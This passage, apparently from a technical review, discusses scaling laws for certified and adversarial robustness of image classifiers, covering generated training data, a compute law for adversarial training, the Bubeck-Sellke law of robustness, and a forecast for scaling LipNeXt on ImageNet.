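| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 + 4 million | 6.3 | 70.6% → 78.3% | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 + 1 million | 4.4 | 40.2% → 49.1% | 2.0 |
| ImageNet | 1.28 million + 2 million | 1.4 | 37.6% → 40.7% | 2.3 |

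At 5 points per doubling, BRONet would have certified over 100% of the CIFAR-10 images. The averages also obscure diminishing returns, since the first generated images probably add the most. When Prach and Lampert trained on up to a million generated images, the gains for their 1-Lipschitz networks eventually faded. They suggest that the fixed network size and the lower quality of generated images may both contribute.

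More training on the same images helped less than more images did, and the curves flattened as the number of epochs grew.

A theorem in the same paper shows that robust classification can require an extreme amount of data. Each input has 22 coordinates equal to +1 or −1 and a 23rd that is tiny. An arbitrary rule assigns a label to each of the 2²² combinations, and the sign of the tiny coordinate always matches the label. A classifier that uses only that sign is perfectly accurate, but an attacker can erase the sign with a very small change, so a robust classifier has to learn the rule. 50,000 examples cover at most 1.2% of the combinations, and the classifier can only guess the rest, so its expected robust accuracy is at most 50.6%.

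CIFAR-10 has a milder version of this problem. Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions in which the images vary most, leaving 2% of the variance. A standard network still reached 85% accuracy on what remained, but a 1-Lipschitz network certified 9%.

### A compute law for adversarial training

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured parameters, data and compute together, but for adversarial training. They trained WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images, at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. They then fitted the loss under attack to

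loss = A/N^a + B/D^b + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. E is the loss that remains however large N and D become. B and E also depend on how realistic the generated images are.

Training took about 7,822 × N × D operations, where N is the network's size in parameters and D is the number of training images. For a given amount of compute, the best N grows roughly as compute^0.48 and the best D as compute^0.52. With ten times the compute, the network should therefore be 3.0 times as large and train on 3.3 times as many images. The scaling law made useful predictions. A network less than a third the size of the previous record holder, trained with the same compute, had 71.59% accuracy under attack, 0.9 points higher than the record holder.

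Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that human-level robustness would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 H100 GPUs. They expect accuracy under attack to level off near 90%, and attribute this ceiling to attacks that change an image so much that its label no longer fits. They base this explanation on a small study with three people from their own team and GPT-4.

None of these numbers applies directly to certificates. The law predicts accuracy under attack, which can be high when certified accuracy is almost zero. WideResNets also have no limit on their Lipschitz constant, so A and a describe a different relation between size and fit. The ceiling depends on the radius too, and an ℓ∞ change of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 can have an ℓ2 length of 1.74, twelve times the usual ℓ2 radius of 36/255.

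The method carries over to certified networks. LipNeXt uses each weight at 256 positions, with one multiplication and one addition each time, and a training step takes about three times as much computation as a forward pass, so training takes 2 × 256 × 3 = 1,536 operations per parameter per image. For the two-billion-parameter network, 400 epochs on ImageNet take about 1.7 × 10²¹ operations, comparable to the largest run by Bartoldson's group. Fitting the formula to certified networks would require varying N and D together, but the LipNeXt experiments varied only N.

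Results for ordinary networks can reverse the ranking of data and parameters, with parameters helping more. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel et al., 2025) compared 36 existing vision models under attacks such as geometric masks and style changes. Ten times the data lowered the attacks' success rate by 3.2 points, while ten times the parameters lowered it by 13.4. The two effects are hard to separate because larger models were usually also trained on more data. The attacks also had no size limit of the kind a certificate could cover.

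### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, give a theoretical reason to expect robust networks to be large. Their theorem concerns functions with p parameters that map an input of d values to one number, fitted to n independent examples with labels between −1 and 1. It makes three assumptions:

- A small change in the parameters changes the function only slightly, and the parameters are not extremely large.
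- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any function with a small Lipschitz constant takes nearly the same value on almost all of them. Gaussian data have this property, and the theorem also allows mixtures of such distributions.
- The labels are noisy, so that even the best possible prediction has a mean squared error of σ² > 0.

Then, with high probability, every such function whose training error is at most σ² − g has a Lipschitz constant of at least about

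(g/σ) × √(nd/p),

ignoring logarithmic factors. Fitting n labels takes only about n parameters, but fitting them with a Lipschitz constant that does not grow with n or d takes about nd. Halving the lower bound takes four times as many parameters.

The proof starts with a fixed function of Lipschitz constant L and random labels of +1 and −1. Isoperimetry makes the function almost constant, so it matches all n labels with probability at most about e^(−nd/L²). A family with p parameters contains roughly e^p functions that differ noticeably, so the probability that any of them fits all the labels is at most about e^(p − nd/L²), which is negligible if L is much smaller than √(nd/p).

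About nd parameters are also enough when the inputs are well separated. One can store every training example and place a smooth bump of the right height on each, which takes n(d + 1) numbers. Such a function fits the training set robustly but may be useless on new images. The theorem concerns only fitting the training set, so it does not predict certified accuracy on a test set.

Bubeck and Sellke estimate that ImageNet requires 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters, a figure they call highly speculative. They get it by multiplying 14 million images by an effective dimension about a hundred times smaller than the number of pixel values. The usual training set has only 1.28 million images, which lowers the estimate to between 10⁹ and 10¹⁰. LipNeXt is already in that range, yet it certifies only 22.4% of the images at radius 1. Bubeck and Sellke also cite an estimate of 40 for the effective dimension, which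 would require only 51 million parameters, while the full 150,528 dimensions would require 190 billion. This range is too wide for the law to help in choosing a network size.

Later work has relaxed the law's assumptions. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, prove a bound of order √(n/p) for any distribution on a bounded region, which is weaker than the original bound by a factor of √d. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), others have extended the law from squared error to common classification losses. Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, covers functions with K outputs, such as class scores. In general, this weakens the bound on the ordinary Lipschitz constant by a factor of √K, or about 32 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Peter also cites a result that random-features models stay non-robust however many parameters they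 have.

### Whether the Lipschitz constraint limits the fit

The opposing view is that extra parameters cannot help much, because the Lipschitz constraint itself limits what a network can fit. Lai and colleagues base their argument on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of functions can match random signs. For a margin loss between 0 and 1, they bound it by

L × average length of the images / τ,

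where τ is the margin at which the loss reaches zero. The number of parameters does not appear, so a small L would limit even an enormous network.

At realistic values, however, the bound is vacuous. A CIFAR-10 image with pixel values around 0.5 has an ℓ2 length of about 28, and certifying a radius of 36/255 requires a margin of 0.2. With L = 1, the bound is 28/0.2 = 140, but the complexity of a loss between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 1.

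An experiment by Prach and Lampert is stronger evidence for the opposite conclusion. They trained 1-Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10 for 3,000 epochs, without image augmentation and with a loss that penalizes small margins. A fully connected network was certifiably robust on almost all training images even at radius 1, but on far fewer test images. At least on CIFAR-10, the Lipschitz constraint does not prevent a network from fitting the training data robustly.

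Hu, Leino and colleagues had reported that LiResNet could not even overfit CIFAR-10. Training length may explain the difference, since Prach and Lampert note that robust overfitting seems to take many epochs. They also caution that a network able to fit 50,000 images may be too small for a much larger dataset. Capacity could therefore still be a bottleneck on ImageNet, where LipNeXt keeps improving with width. Publishing certified accuracy on the ImageNet training images would show whether capacity is a bottleneck there.

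### Extrapolating LipNeXt to eight billion parameters

Suppose we want to predict LipNeXt's certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1 after two more doublings, from 2.15 to 8.6 billion parameters. With 32 layers, the larger model would have a width of about 11,600. The 2.15-billion-parameter model reaches 22.4%, and the forecast depends on how the gains continue.

| Assumption about each doubling | Total gain | Forecast |
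|---|---|---|
| It adds half as much as the one before | 1.0 points | 23.4% |
| It adds 1.3 points, as from 1 to 2 billion | 2.6 points | 25.0% |
| It raises certified accuracy by 6.2% of its value | 2.8 points | 25.2% |
| It adds 1.8 points, as on 400 classes | 3.6 points | 26.0% |

Random variation adds uncertainty. The second forecast equals 3 × 22.4 − 2 × 21.1, which magnifies errors in the two measured figures. If each figure varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the forecast has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √(3² + 2²) = 1.8 points. A reasonable summary is 25%, give or take two points.

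Training for 400 epochs would take about 20 days on eight H100s, compared with five days for the current network. In 32-bit precision, the weights, gradients and Adam's two running averages take up 16 bytes per parameter, or 137 GB not counting activations, so the program would have to split them across GPUs.

Adding parameters alone will not bring LipNeXt level with randomized smoothing, which reaches 52.4% certified accuracy at this radius. Even if every doubling of parameters raised LipNeXt's certified accuracy by a relative 6.2%, it would need 14 more doublings to match that figure, or about 40 trillion parameters.

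Adding generated images looks like a better next step than adding parameters, at least at 36/255. On both CIFAR datasets, LipNeXt gained about four fifths as much from them as BRONet did. If the same ratio held on ImageNet, they would add 2.4 points, compared with 1.8 from doubling the parameters twice more. Even with twice as many training steps, the run would take ten days plus the time to generate the images, compared with 20 days for the larger model.

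### Missing measurements, above all for ℓ∞

For ℓ2, the most useful missing experiment would vary the number of parameters and the number of real ImageNet images together, and repeat a few runs to measure random variation. Without it, nobody can say how to divide a compute budget between parameters and images.

For ℓ∞, even the separate curves are missing. The width experiments on CNN-7 cover only a few widths on small datasets, and mixed losses have so far done worse with generated images. Bubeck and Sellke believe a version of their law holds for ℓ∞, but they proved it only for ℓ2.

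A first study could train CNN-7 on ImageNet64 at half, normal and double width, using a quarter, half and all of the images at each width and the same number of steps in every run. If training time grows with the arithmetic in the convolutions, these nine runs would take about two months on the GPU that De Palma used, not counting tuning. The weight on the IBP bounds would need retuning at every size, and the verifier's time limit should be long enough for the widest network.

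The ℓ∞ Lipschitz network SortNet would be easier to study because it needs neither a weight on the bounds nor a separate proof search. Its scaling curve could show whether more data and parameters help ℓ∞ certificates at all on ImageNet64, though it would not predict CNN-7's curve.
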